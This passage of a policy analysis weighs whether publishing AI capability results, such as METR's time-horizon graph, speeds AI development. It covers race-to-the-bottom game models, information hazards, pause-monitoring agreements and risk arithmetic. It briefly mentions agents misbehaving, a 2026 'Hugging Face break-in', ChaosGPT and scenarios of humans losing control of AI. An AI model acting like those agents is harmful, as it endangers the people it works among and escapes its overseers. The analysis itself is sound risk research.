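One argument that published measurements have sped AI up compares METR's time-horizon graph to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular rate. Gordon Moore, who noticed the pattern and co-founded the chip maker Intel, later called it "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy". Chip companies accepted the curve as the normal rate of progress and feared falling behind, so they invested enough to keep up with it. Carver Mead, who coined the name, said that for those making the chips it was about "what you're allowed to believe". The author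 argues that the time-horizon graph likewise both predicts progress and helps to cause it. This could happen even if no company trained on METR's tasks or tried to raise its score on them, although the author believes companies do try to raise their scores.

METR had faced a similar complaint on a forum, from someone who found the graph very helpful but thought that what it measured was almost the last thing companies should be trying to improve. A METR employee, speaking personally, accepted that it is hard to draw attention to such a measure during a boom without adding to the hype. But the employee argued that companies already believed in self-improving AI and were openly aiming for it, while the public didn't know it might be feasible within a few years. METR was telling the public what companies already thought, as well as speaking to policymakers and helping companies write their scaling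 policies.

The employee also described what the world would look like if the graph mainly increased investment in self-improving AI. Companies would ask METR how to make their models better agents. Business customers would choose between models by time horizon. Leaked or published company plans would include targets such as a 16-hour horizon by the second quarter. None of this was happening, as far as the employee could tell. Moore's law probably sped up chip making because it let companies plan for the next generation of chips, but it is much harder to plan around time horizons.

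An employee of a leading AI company added that people exaggerate how much the companies care about benchmarks. The companies have hundreds of millions of users, and an ordinary person choosing between two chatbots doesn't know or care about their scores. According to the employee, their company did care about long tasks and automating AI research, and had said so openly, but METR's benchmark was not the reason.

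Both employees know more than most people about how companies use the graph, but they also have an interest in thinking it harmless. Their account is hard to reconcile with the report in The Star that the companies fought over their scores, although the article gives no example of a company changing its research to win. When a company releases a model, it may well boast about a high score even if it didn't plan the model's training around that score.

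The reply is convincing about planning. Chip making depends on many separate firms being ready for the same generation of chips at the same time, so they benefit from a shared schedule. An AI company trains its models largely in-house and can set its own goals. The time horizon is also a poor target because it is so unstable. METR (2026) lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20% when it fixed a mistake in its calculations, and its tasks are becoming too easy for the best models.

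The reply is less convincing about money. AI does depend on outside suppliers for chips, buildings and electricity, who must decide years in advance how much to build. Someone financing a power station for a data centre needs to believe that demand will keep growing, and a graph that has risen steadily for six years helps persuade them. Another forum participant objected that AI progress follows scaling laws, which relate a model's ability to its size, data and computing power and don't depend on anyone's will. But scaling laws only describe what a given amount of computing power will achieve. People still decide how much computing power to buy, and the graph could influence them.

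The employee also said that more capable agents had misbehaved somewhat less than expected, and that the graph was therefore unlikely to push them past a dangerous level soon. That is not very reassuring after the Hugging Face break-in.

The two sides also disagree about what the public knows. The critic thinks ordinary people who use AI every day already have a fairly good idea of what it can do, even if most are judging by its performance six months ago. But if AI's capabilities double every four months, a six-month-old impression is too low by a factor of nearly three. Most people also use AI for short tasks, so they learn little about what an agent can do in a day.

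### What the timing shows

If METR's graph had greatly accelerated AI, progress should have sped up after METR published it in March 2025. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the faster growth to April 2024, eleven months before the graph. From April 2024 to the end of 2025, the best score rose by about 15 points a year, roughly 90% faster than before. Epoch's later analysis, with data to September 2026, gives a similar rate of about 14 points a year since September 2024.

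METR's own data point the same way. Rein told Filan that, as he remembers it, his colleague Ben West drew the first version of the graph in December 2024, probably using only that year's models. Those models already showed a four-month doubling time, and the slower seven-month trend appeared only when the team added older models. In September 2025, Rein's best guess was that the four-month trend had continued, though he had very little confidence in it.

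So the graph can't have caused the acceleration of 2024, and Epoch's index shows no second acceleration of similar size afterwards. This is good evidence against a large effect, but a small one could easily go unnoticed. If the graph made progress 5% faster, the index would rise by 14.7 points a year instead of 14, a smaller difference than the gap between Epoch's two estimates. Over the 18 months from March 2025 to September 2026, that would still add up to about 27 days of progress, a meaningful loss of preparation time for anyone who thinks days matter.

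The graph might also have had a larger effect than the steady rate suggests. If progress would otherwise have slowed as easy improvements ran out, extra investment could have kept the rate steady. Data centres take a year or more to build and models take months to train, so money that the graph attracted in early 2026 may not have produced a new model yet. The timing is also evidence about only one graph. Scores on older benchmarks, which developers and researchers had been publishing for years, could have helped cause the acceleration of 2024.

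Spending doesn't settle the question either. The Star suggests that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope of keeping the graph's line rising. But they had other reasons to spend, including customers' demand for AI and fear of being left behind, and spending was growing before the graph existed. Rein thinks that growth in money and computing power may itself produce the trend in time horizons. In that case, the graph and the spending would have risen together even if no investor had seen the graph.

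Better evidence would come from records of individual decisions, such as an investment committee's reasons for approving a data centre. *How to game the METR plot* suspects from anecdotes that the graph has influenced significant investments, but admits to having no first-hand knowledge of boardroom discussions. If the graph accounted for even 1% of $300 billion in spending, that would be $3 billion, or 120 times what Open Philanthropy granted for agent benchmarks. The graph probably did bring some investment forward, since investors cite it and few would do so if they learned nothing from it. Its effect on when powerful AI arrives is more likely to be days or weeks than many months, but this is a judgement, as nobody has measured the effect.

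### Publishing less, or publishing differently

Evaluators can reduce the cost of publication without giving it up. The table lists the main options and what people lose with each.

| Choice | How it could limit acceleration | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the tasks private | Developers can't train on them or use them to find weaknesses | Outsiders can't check whether the tasks are fair and realistic |
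| Pool results across models | Companies can't use the scores to compete with each other | The public can't tell which company has reached a capability threshold |
| Publish no leaderboard | Companies have less reason to compete for first place | Convenience, though readers can still rank the models if their scores are public |
| Withhold transcripts and agent designs | Developers can't copy useful techniques | Outsiders can't tell whether a model lacked the ability or the testers did a poor job of elicitation |
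| Release results less often | Investors and the press have fewer occasions for excitement | The results go out of date |

METR publishes no leaderboard, doesn't colour the models on its graph by company, and keeps many tasks private, though a METR employee said the privacy is largely to stop the answers from leaking into training data. It also discusses risks in its paper and publishes caveats and follow-up studies. These choices probably do a little to limit any acceleration, but the graph still became famous, and developers can still learn roughly which skills to train from the public descriptions of the tasks.

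When METR, then called ARC Evals, published its first results in 2023, it gave the number of agents that completed each task, which made models harder to compare. A reader of Christiano's essay had worried that companies would compete to do best on the tests, and had suggested publishing only the best result on each task across all models. METR now publishes a separate time horizon for each model, so it no longer has this protection against competition.

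Pooling results deserves more attention, because most of the public benefit comes from knowing what the best systems can do, whoever made them. Developers and regulators could still receive the individual results they need to apply a threshold. The main weakness is that only a few companies make the most advanced models, so if the best score jumps just after a release, readers will guess which model was responsible. An evaluator could make guessing harder by publishing pooled results at fixed intervals.

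The interval between published results can't be very long. If time horizons double every four months, a figure that is a year old is too low by a factor of eight, and one that is three months old is too low by a factor of about 1.7. A legislator could still use quarterly results, but annual ones could be badly misleading.

The METR employee mentioned more drastic options, such as making a worse benchmark or seeking less publicity. None appealed to the employee at the time, although they might in future. These options would reduce the graph's influence on everyone, not just investors.

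*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* proposes that evaluators put more effort into tests that imply how companies should develop AI. Its example is METR's work on monitorability, which is how easily people can monitor what an AI system is doing. A company that tries to beat its rivals on such a test makes its models easier to supervise. But a monitorability test can't show that a model has become able to help someone make a weapon, so no one can use it to decide when safeguards against that are needed.

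## What rivals do when they know each other's capabilities

Published results may also change how carefully developers work. A company that learns a rival is close behind might skip safety tests to stay ahead, even if the results bring no new money into AI. Christiano's calculations of lost and regained time would then leave out one harm of sharing knowledge of capabilities.

### Why knowledge can hurt a group

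In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability) of a lone rational decision-maker. Suppose only one company is developing AI, and its new model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Releasing a safe model is worth 10, releasing a dangerous one is worth −20, and shelving the model is worth 0. Without a test, releasing the model is worth −5 on average, so the company shelves it. With a free and accurate test, the company releases the model only if it is safe, which is worth 5 on average. A test that didn't change the decision would leave the company no better or worse off, because it could still do whatever it would have done without the test.

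The proof assumes that nobody else behaves differently because of the information. Suppose two neighbours are about to agree to share the cost if either house floods. Then someone publishes a map showing which house will flood, and the owner of the other house refuses to sign. If both neighbours dislike risk, they would have preferred, before seeing the map, that nobody publish it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in 2011 for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. Instructions for making a weapon are an example. But in a race, information can be hazardous even if nobody learns how to do anything new, because knowing who is ahead may make the competitors more reckless.

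### A race to be first

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) makes this argument precise with a simple mathematical model. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

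A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Abandoning safety can raise a team's score by at most one point, so μ determines how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. Capability in this model means a team's ability to build AI first, which a test of its current AI system doesn't quite measure.

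Armstrong and colleagues looked for the equilibrium in each of three states of knowledge. In equilibrium, no team would gain by changing only its own choice. To shorten the formulas, let *K* = *en* − *e* + 1.

| What the teams know | Probability of disaster | When the formula applies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about themselves | 1 − μ/(*en*) | μ below *en*; otherwise 0 |
| Their own capability (private) | 1 − *n*μ/((*n* + 1)*K*) | μ below *K* |
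| Their own capability (private) | *K*^*n*/((*n* + 1)μ^*n*) | μ at least *K* |
| Every team's capability (public) | 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) | μ below *e* |
| Every team's capability (public) | 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (μ − *e*)^(*n* + 1)/(*e*(*n* + 1)μ^*n*) | μ at least *e* |

If two teams have an enmity of 1, μ = 2, and neither knows anything about capabilities, cutting safety by one percentage point raises a team's chance of winning by half a point. But the team would win half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds a point to the risk of disaster. At full safety the gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to reduce safety and the risk is zero.

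If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that capability. A weak team cuts safety because it would otherwise probably lose, while a strong team can be careful and still have a good chance of winning. The stronger team wins, and its capability averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3 and the risk is 33%.

Now suppose capabilities are public, and the leader has 1.5 and its rival 1.2. If the leader chose full safety, its score would be 0.5, and the rival could beat it by lowering its own safety to just under 0.7. The leader would then have to lower its safety too, and this would continue until the leader's safety reached 0.3, giving it a score of 1.2. The rival could match that only by abandoning safety completely, which would make disaster certain if it won. So the leader wins, with a 70% chance of disaster.

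In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The closer the second team is, the more the leader has to cut safety. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk in this case is 42%. Other values give quite different results.

| Teams | Enmity | μ | No knowledge | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
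| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Public knowledge does the most damage in relative terms when μ is 10. With private knowledge, a large risk arises only if both teams are weak, but with public knowledge it arises whenever they are close in capability. Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low. A team that doesn't much mind losing won't take large risks to overtake, so a leader that knows it is ahead can take more precautions.

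With five teams, it hardly matters whether capabilities are private or public, and most of the harm comes from the number of competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a similar result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. Several companies compete to build the most advanced AI, so making capabilities public may have a smaller effect than the two-team case suggests.

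The model is also a poor argument against publication specifically, because in the two-team case 33 of the 42 percentage points appear when each team learns its own capability. Taken literally, it is mainly an argument against developers testing their own systems, which hardly anyone opposes. It also assumes that every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking, so it leaves out the benefit Christiano cared about most, correcting developers who underestimate their own systems.

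### When the leader can lose

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of this set-up but drops the assumption that the highest score always wins. Research involves luck, so a team with fewer resources sometimes wins. In the paper's model of two competing states, a state with score *k*₁ beats one with score *k*₂ with probability *e*^(*mk*₁)/(*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)), where *e* is now the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity.

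The number *m* measures how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. If *m* is 0, the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.3 gives a 57% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 86% when it is 6 and 99.8% when it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the one from 2013.

Luck makes cutting corners on safety less attractive, because doing so improves the odds of winning only slightly. The equations imply that two evenly matched states with an enmity of 1 that know each other's capabilities choose a safety level of 2/*m* if *m* is above 2. That is 40% when *m* is 5 and 10% when it is 20. If *m* is 2 or less, they take no risk. In the 2013 model, evenly matched teams abandon safety entirely.

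As decisiveness falls, private knowledge becomes more dangerous relative to public knowledge. A state that knows it is weak still takes risks, and a strong state can't tell that its rival is too far behind to be a threat. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore found that public knowledge is the most dangerous case only in highly decisive races. For μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, it becomes the most dangerous when *m* is above 6, though this threshold would differ for other values. With the same μ and enmity, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49% for both private and public knowledge, so the two are almost equally dangerous in the original model.

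Emery-Xu and colleagues write in a plain-language summary of their work that there is no information hazard unless the race is highly decisive. This is true of the choice between private knowledge, where each state knows only its own capabilities, and public knowledge, where it also knows its rivals'. But states that know nothing about capabilities, even their own, are always at least as safe as states with private knowledge.

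They also let the loser cause harm, for example by running dangerous tests before the race is over. Risk then rises under all three knowledge conditions. Each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution, so it has less reason to be careful, much as countries do too little to cut carbon emissions when others share the benefit. Weak states become somewhat more careful, because their choices matter even if they lose, but not enough to offset the reduced caution of the others.

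Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the benefit of openness with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet production of long-range missiles, and the United States, believing it was far behind, hurried to build its own. The researchers argue that honest disclosure might have prevented this. But the Americans learned in 1961 that they were ahead by 40 missiles to 4, and by 1965 they had built more than 1,000. A false belief about Soviet missile numbers can't explain the build-up after 1961. The researchers illustrate the danger of openness with the launch of Sputnik in 1957, which showed the United States that it was behind and led it to speed up its own satellite programme. These cases show that both effects are possible, but not how often each occurs.

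It matters a good deal how decisive the race to build AI is, but nobody has measured it. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in the early, uncertain stages of a technology, and high near the end or when researchers are improving something that already works. In 2023 they cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. By their criteria, the race has probably become more decisive since then, because companies are now improving a working technology and expect AI to automate much of their research soon. If a company that automated its research slightly earlier could pull away from the others, a small lead would matter enormously. But several companies earn large revenues from AI at the same time, so coming second is far from disastrous.

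There is also some evidence that competitors who know they are losing don't give up as readily as the case for openness requires. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and that participants responded to their opponent's previous choice. People's choices in a game are weak evidence about companies with boards and lawyers, but they show that being behind can encourage risk-taking.

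### If one rule binds every team

Capability-gated rules are meant to provide a common threshold that binds every team, but neither model contains such a threshold or an outsider who can impose one. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of the field, notes that existing models mostly cover winner-takes-all races. It leaves open how shared safety infrastructure would change companies' incentives.

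A simple way to represent such a rule is to add a minimum safety level to the 2013 model. The following example is an inference from that model, not a published finding. If the same two teams, with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, cannot choose a safety level below 0.5, the weaker team can score at most 0.7. The leader can match that score with a safety level of 0.8, so the chance of disaster falls from 70% to 20%.

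If capabilities are private, the leader can't tell how much safety it can add without falling behind, so the rule helps less. A team with a capability of 1.5 raises its safety level only from 75% to about 83%. The table gives the average risk for two teams with an enmity of 1 and μ = 2.

| Minimum safety level | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 42% |
| 25% | 30% | 25% |
| 50% | 22% | 11% |
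| 75% | 11% | 3% |

A common safety minimum above about 13% therefore reverses the result, making public knowledge safer than private knowledge. Publicity does harm in the original model because each team knows that the other could abandon safety completely, which the rule prevents.

This depends on everyone following the rule when the race is close. A promise that lapses when a careless rival catches up, as Anthropic's now does, gives no protection in the races where most of the danger lies in the model. The calculation also holds only if a regulator can measure safety and catch anyone who falls short.

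A government that knew both teams' capabilities could regulate only the most dangerous races. For example, it could require full safety only when the teams' capabilities were within 0.5 of each other. Those races make up 44% of all races but account for 80% of the risk, so the rule would cut the total risk from 42% to about 8%. A government that didn't know the capabilities could do about as well by setting a minimum safety level for everyone, but this would also restrict the less dangerous races. The minimum would have to be about 58% if the teams knew each other's capabilities, and about 80% if each knew only its own.

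Such a government is more like Good's lone decision-maker than the teams are, because it isn't trying to win. His theorem still doesn't strictly apply, since companies react to the rules the government makes. The government could also act on confidential results, although enforcing the rule would reveal to both teams that they were close. If the government learns the results and does nothing, the original model applies again.

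A minimum standard may also have effects that this calculation misses. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator that announces minimum safety levels before two players decide how much to invest, and concludes that weak regulation can backfire. Even a weak rule helps in the calculation above, so the effect of a weak rule seems to depend on who has to follow it and how the players affect each other.

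### When rivals can respond

In the 2013 and 2023 models, each side chooses once. Real companies can watch each other and change course, so they can also use information to respond to a rival's choices. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop AI. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the fastest a firm can develop AI. When the most advanced AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.

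In one model, firms can either race or pace, which means progressing no faster than safety research does. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is intermediate, either racing or pacing can be stable, because a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. If it is high enough, pacing is stable and permanent racing is not. The model's safety threshold marks where the risk begins. Nobody enforces it, and the firms slow down only to protect their own profits.

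Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm can hide its latest progress until it releases a product. If safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, a firm that secretly races for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. At intermediate levels of danger, firms therefore keep pacing themselves only if rivals find out about each other's progress soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within the companies, such as METR, could shorten the delay. Disclosing internal capabilities therefore makes restraint easier in this model, unlike in the 2013 model, where it makes recklessness more likely.

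However, learning sooner what a rival is doing doesn't always help. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same two economists, studies firms that can stop for good but can't restart. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond a definite limit. If they find out slowly, both may race until disaster. But a firm may also doubt that its rival would ever stop. When that doubt is moderate, somewhat faster detection can make matters worse, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. Cooperation returns only when detection becomes fast enough.

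Monitoring also costs money, and it can lose its value over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a pause agreed between two countries, one six months behind the other. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly carried on while the leader stopped. Both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so after 24 months, catching up in secret would take less than six. The leader then has less time to respond to cheating and needs more monitoring to deter it.

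In Gan's example, the agreement remains worthwhile for both countries for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. If monitoring costs stay the same but both countries also carry out matching safety research that each can verify, the agreement remains worthwhile for 25.5 months. These figures depend on assumed costs and values, so they are not a forecast. But they suggest that cheaper and quicker ways to check what a rival is doing could be very valuable, and that a pause that works in its first year could fail in its third.

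## Weighing the benefits against the costs

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano put the benefits of sharing at 5 to 10 times the harm from acceleration, though he called this ratio a "wild guess". He believed that realistic improvements in people's understanding could cut the risk from AI "by tens of percent". Cotra gave no figures for how far the benefits of measuring AI capabilities outweigh the harm from acceleration.

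His reasons support the claim that the benefits exceed the cost better than they support his estimate of how much. He argued that published results teach insiders little, that extra enthusiasm has diminishing returns and that some of the lost time comes back later. These points make the acceleration cost smaller, but they don't show that the benefits are five times the cost rather than twice or twenty times. He asserted the reduction in risk without deriving it, and admitted that it is hard to quantify because increases in understanding are hard to measure.

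Christiano also writes that the time that comes back is part of why his estimate "would only be a 15-30% reduction", but he doesn't explain this figure. He may mean that acceleration cancels 15–30% of the benefit, which would make the benefit 3.3 to 6.7 times the harm. A ratio of 5 to 10 means that acceleration cancels 10–20%. The two ranges overlap, so this is hardly a serious contradiction, but the figure adds no independent support for the ratio.

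The estimated risk reduction of "tens of percent" is for a broad improvement in what people know about AI. One evaluator's results would contribute only a small part of that improvement, and presumably only a small part of the acceleration too. So even though the risk reduction figure is far too large for a single evaluator, the ratio of risk reduction to acceleration could still be right.

Christiano expected readers to find it suspicious that so many considerations favoured sharing. He replied that he had supported the Evals project because he thought its benefits easily outweighed its downsides. That explains why he was defending such a one-sided case, but it doesn't make his estimate more reliable. People who choose the project that looks best to them tend to choose one whose benefits they have overestimated.

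### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20% if nobody publishes anything, and publication leads to precautions that remove a fifth of this risk, or 4 percentage points. Suppose publication also brings powerful AI forward by 30 days, after subtracting any later slowdown, and each lost day adds 0.02 points of risk, for a total of 0.6 points. The reduction in risk is then about 6.7 times the increase, and the overall risk falls from 20% to 16.6%. These numbers are invented to show how the argument works, and chosen to fall within Christiano's range.

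Now let the precautions work only with probability *q*. The acceleration happens either way, so sharing reduces risk when

4*q* > 0.6, which means *q* > 0.6/4 = 15%.

A failed precaution may also do harm of its own, if people relax because they think the tests have the danger under control. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* gives a reason to worry about this: evaluations can't establish an upper bound on what a model can do, so a reassuring result may be wrong. If this false reassurance adds 1 point of risk whenever the precautions fail, sharing reduces risk when

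4*q* − (1 − *q*) > 0.6, so 5*q* > 1.6 and *q* > 32%.

A fairly small penalty therefore more than doubles the required probability.

Precautions rarely succeed or fail completely, but the same algebra applies if *q* is the average share of the possible benefit that they deliver. By 2026, thresholds had led to working safeguards against misuse and to restrictions on Astra, but Anthropic had also withdrawn its pledge to pause. Given this record, it is hard to argue that precautions deliver almost nothing. However, it is quite plausible that *q* is between 15% and 32%, and in that range the conclusion depends on how much false reassurance the tests cause.

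It is easy to count failure twice in a calculation like this. If precautions would remove 8 points when they work, and they work half the time, the average benefit is 4 points. That average already includes the failures, so it would be a mistake to halve it again because precautions often fail. Christiano's wording leaves room for this mistake because the claim that understanding "could cut risk" suggests the benefit of success, while the ratio of 5 to 10 sounds like an overall judgement that already includes the failures. If it is, a critic can argue that the ratio is too high, but shouldn't multiply it by *q*.

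### What could reverse the result

The table starts from a 50% chance that the precautions work and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Starting value | Sharing stops paying, without false reassurance | Sharing stops paying, with 1 point of false reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that precautions work | 50% | below 15% | below 32% |
| Share of the risk that working precautions remove | 20% | below 6% | below 11% |
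| Days of acceleration | 30 | above 100 | above 75 |
| Points of risk added per day | 0.02 | above 0.067 | above 0.05 |

If even METR's famous graph brought powerful AI forward by only days or weeks, the amount of acceleration seems unlikely to reverse the result on its own. The other inputs are more worrying, because nobody has measured them and values that aren't extreme would reverse the result.

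The baseline risk affects the size of the result but need not affect whether publication reduces risk overall. If the risk is 2% instead of 20%, and everything else shrinks in proportion, precautions remove 0.4 percentage points and acceleration adds 0.06, so the ratio is still 6.7. Someone who thinks AI is fairly safe can therefore agree about publication with someone who expects disaster, if they agree on what fraction of the risk a day of preparation removes. The severity of a catastrophe doesn't change the direction of the result either, because it multiplies the harm prevented and the harm added by the same amount.

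Getting powerful AI earlier might save lives, which would offset some of the harm from acceleration, but only a little. Even if powerful AI prevented every death, getting it 30 days earlier would be worth only about 0.06 percentage points of extinction risk to people now alive, since a year's delay would be as bad for them as about 0.7 points. That offsets a tenth of the harm from acceleration and lowers the required *q* from 15% to about 13.5%.

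### What a day is worth

No evidence supports the figure of 0.02 points a day, which could be badly wrong. It is hard to estimate because extra time helps only if safety research turns it into protection, and the productivity of that research is "one number that nobody knows" (Gan, 2026, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*).

Gan models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that dominates top human experts at nearly all mental work. His main assumptions, which he borrows from AI Futures Project, are that at full speed this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Another month of safety research makes every later model safer, but it also means another month of exposure to the current one. The value of the month is *mA* − *w*, where *A* is the danger still ahead, *m* is roughly the share of it that a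 month's research removes, and *w* is the danger of running the current model for a month.

At the start of the period, this comes to 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or about 0.117. The unit is cumulative hazard, which adds up the chance of catastrophe at each moment, given that none has happened yet. In ordinary probability, the month is worth about 2.9 percentage points, or 0.1 points a day, which is five times the invented figure.

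Part of the difference comes from Gan's much higher baseline. If the baseline is 20% and research is just as productive, his formula gives about 1.5 points a month, or 0.05 a day. Thirty days of acceleration then raise the risk by 1.5 points instead of 0.6. The precautions would need about a 37% chance of working, or about 50% with false reassurance, and the benefits of working precautions would be only 2.7 times the harm from acceleration. This seriously challenges Christiano's ratio, though Gan calls his magnitudes judgements rather than estimates. He chose the productivity of research to fit a guess that a government cap on risk would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Days lost before his period begins may also matter less, since Christiano expected safety work to become more productive as models improved.

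A lost day can even reduce the risk. In Gan's scenario, the value of an extra month of ordinary safety research falls over time and turns negative after about 16 of the 18 months. By then the current model is already dangerous, and little future danger remains for new research to prevent. If safety research achieves nothing, even an early slowdown can raise the risk. Gan considers a rule that reserves minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, which extends the period from 18 months to 30. When the research is useless, this rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points because people spend longer with each dangerous model.

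In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about how long to wait before launching superintelligence. The longest waits are worthwhile when safety progress is slow enough to take years but fast enough to achieve something. A long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast and nearly pointless if it is very slow.

Doubt about precautions can therefore also be a reason to value extra time less. Soares doubted that anyone would have a workable response once dangerous capabilities arrived. Someone who shares that doubt because the technical problem looks hopeless should also expect an extra month of research to achieve little. If precautions have a 10% chance of working and each lost day adds only 0.005 points of risk, sharing removes 0.4 points of risk and the lost month adds 0.15, so sharing is still worthwhile. The case against sharing is stronger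 for someone who thinks companies and governments will ignore the test results while researchers make good use of extra time. That view is coherent and may be the best version of the objection.

### Whether publication makes precautions work

A developer can apply its own thresholds using private results, and a regulator can use confidential ones. The calculation so far has assumed that there would be no precautions without publication, but only the precautions that publication adds should count as its benefit. If precautions would work 40% of the time with private results and 50% with public ones, publication removes 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 points of risk and adds 0.6 through acceleration. To offset the acceleration, it has to raise the probability that precautions work by at least 15 percentage points, before counting any harm from false reassurance.

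Publishing capability results could make precautions more likely, because outsiders can't criticise a test they never hear about, and legislators are unlikely to regulate an ability they don't believe AI has. OpenAI argues in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that governments need to see how capabilities are evolving to judge whether precautions are warranted. But it proposes creating institutions to evaluate frontier AI and inform policymakers, which wouldn't require publishing every result. IFP, which favours publication, also wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, at least $84 million a year. If such a body worked well, it would make precautions more likely, and publication would add less.

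Test results are more useful to a government that can act on them. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) recommend that governments avoid overregulating AI in the short term while they build the capacity to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. They think some policies of this kind would reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation. A government that had followed this advice could respond much better to an alarming result, whether it learned of the result from a public report or a private briefing.

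Publication could also make precautions less likely to work. In the race models, a developer that learns a rival is close may cut back on safety unless a common rule prevents it. So the effect of publication on *q*, and therefore the value of sharing, depends partly on whether governments already have binding rules in place.

A commenter on *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* suggested starting from what people would do anyway. The example was ChaosGPT, an AI agent that a user set up in 2023 to destroy humanity. If people are about to build something like that, first testing a similar agent carefully in a controlled setting is clearly an improvement. Building a better version that nobody else would have tried is much harder to defend. Whether others would soon have discovered a result matters in the same way when deciding whether to publish it.

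If everyone already knows what AI systems can do, a new result changes nobody's behaviour, so it produces neither precautions nor acceleration. If only a tenth of the audience learns anything, both the 4 points and the 0.6 fall by about nine-tenths, so the ratio stays the same but the decision matters less. A favourable ratio therefore doesn't show that a project is worth much effort.

But the benefit and the cost needn't shrink at the same rate. Suppose 90% of the relevant investors already know about an ability but only half of the relevant policymakers do. The benefit falls to 2 points and the cost to 0.06, so publishing looks well worthwhile. If officials have had private briefings and investors haven't, the benefit might fall to 0.4 points and the cost only to 0.3, and precautions would have to work three-quarters of the time for publishing to break even. An evaluator deciding whether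 to publish should therefore find out who doesn't yet know about the ability, which is easier than estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

Christiano expected sharing to become less valuable over time. He thought most of the risk over the next few years came from the possibility that AI would take humanity by surprise, and that dangerous capabilities would later become increasingly clear to everyone. His ratio is therefore a guess about 2023. People have since learned a good deal about what agents can do from the break-ins of 2026, but their knowledge is still far from complete.

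### Estimates without data

Multiplying guesses together can make them look more precise than they are. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) warns that some uncertainty can't be reduced to a probability, and that it spreads when uncertain factors multiply. In the invented example, the benefit is 3.3 times the cost if precautions have a 50% chance of working. If each of the four inputs in the table could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.2, if every error counts against sharing, to 53, if every error favours it.

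The errors probably won't all be in the same direction. If they are independent, and a factor of two is one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, there is about a one in five chance that sharing does more harm than good, even with a ratio of 3.3. Someone who maximises expected value would share anyway, because the likely gains are larger than the likely losses.

An estimate of the typical effect can also miss rare outcomes. Suppose a published evaluation usually brings powerful AI forward by 20 days, but has a 1% chance of revealing a technique that brings it forward by 1,000 days. The average is then about 30 days, a third of which comes from the rare case. This risk is a good reason to check the details of an agent's design before publishing them, but a much weaker reason to withhold a score.

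An evaluator who withholds results to reduce risk is acting as if *q* were below the break-even point, even without estimating it. The calculation is useful mainly because people only need to know which side of that threshold *q* is on. Whether precautions work 40% or 70% of the time doesn't affect the decision if both figures are well above the threshold. But if Gan's value for a day is right and the threshold is 37% or 50%, many reasonable estimates of *q* will fall close to it, and the calculation will do little to settle whether to share results.

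### Precaution on both sides

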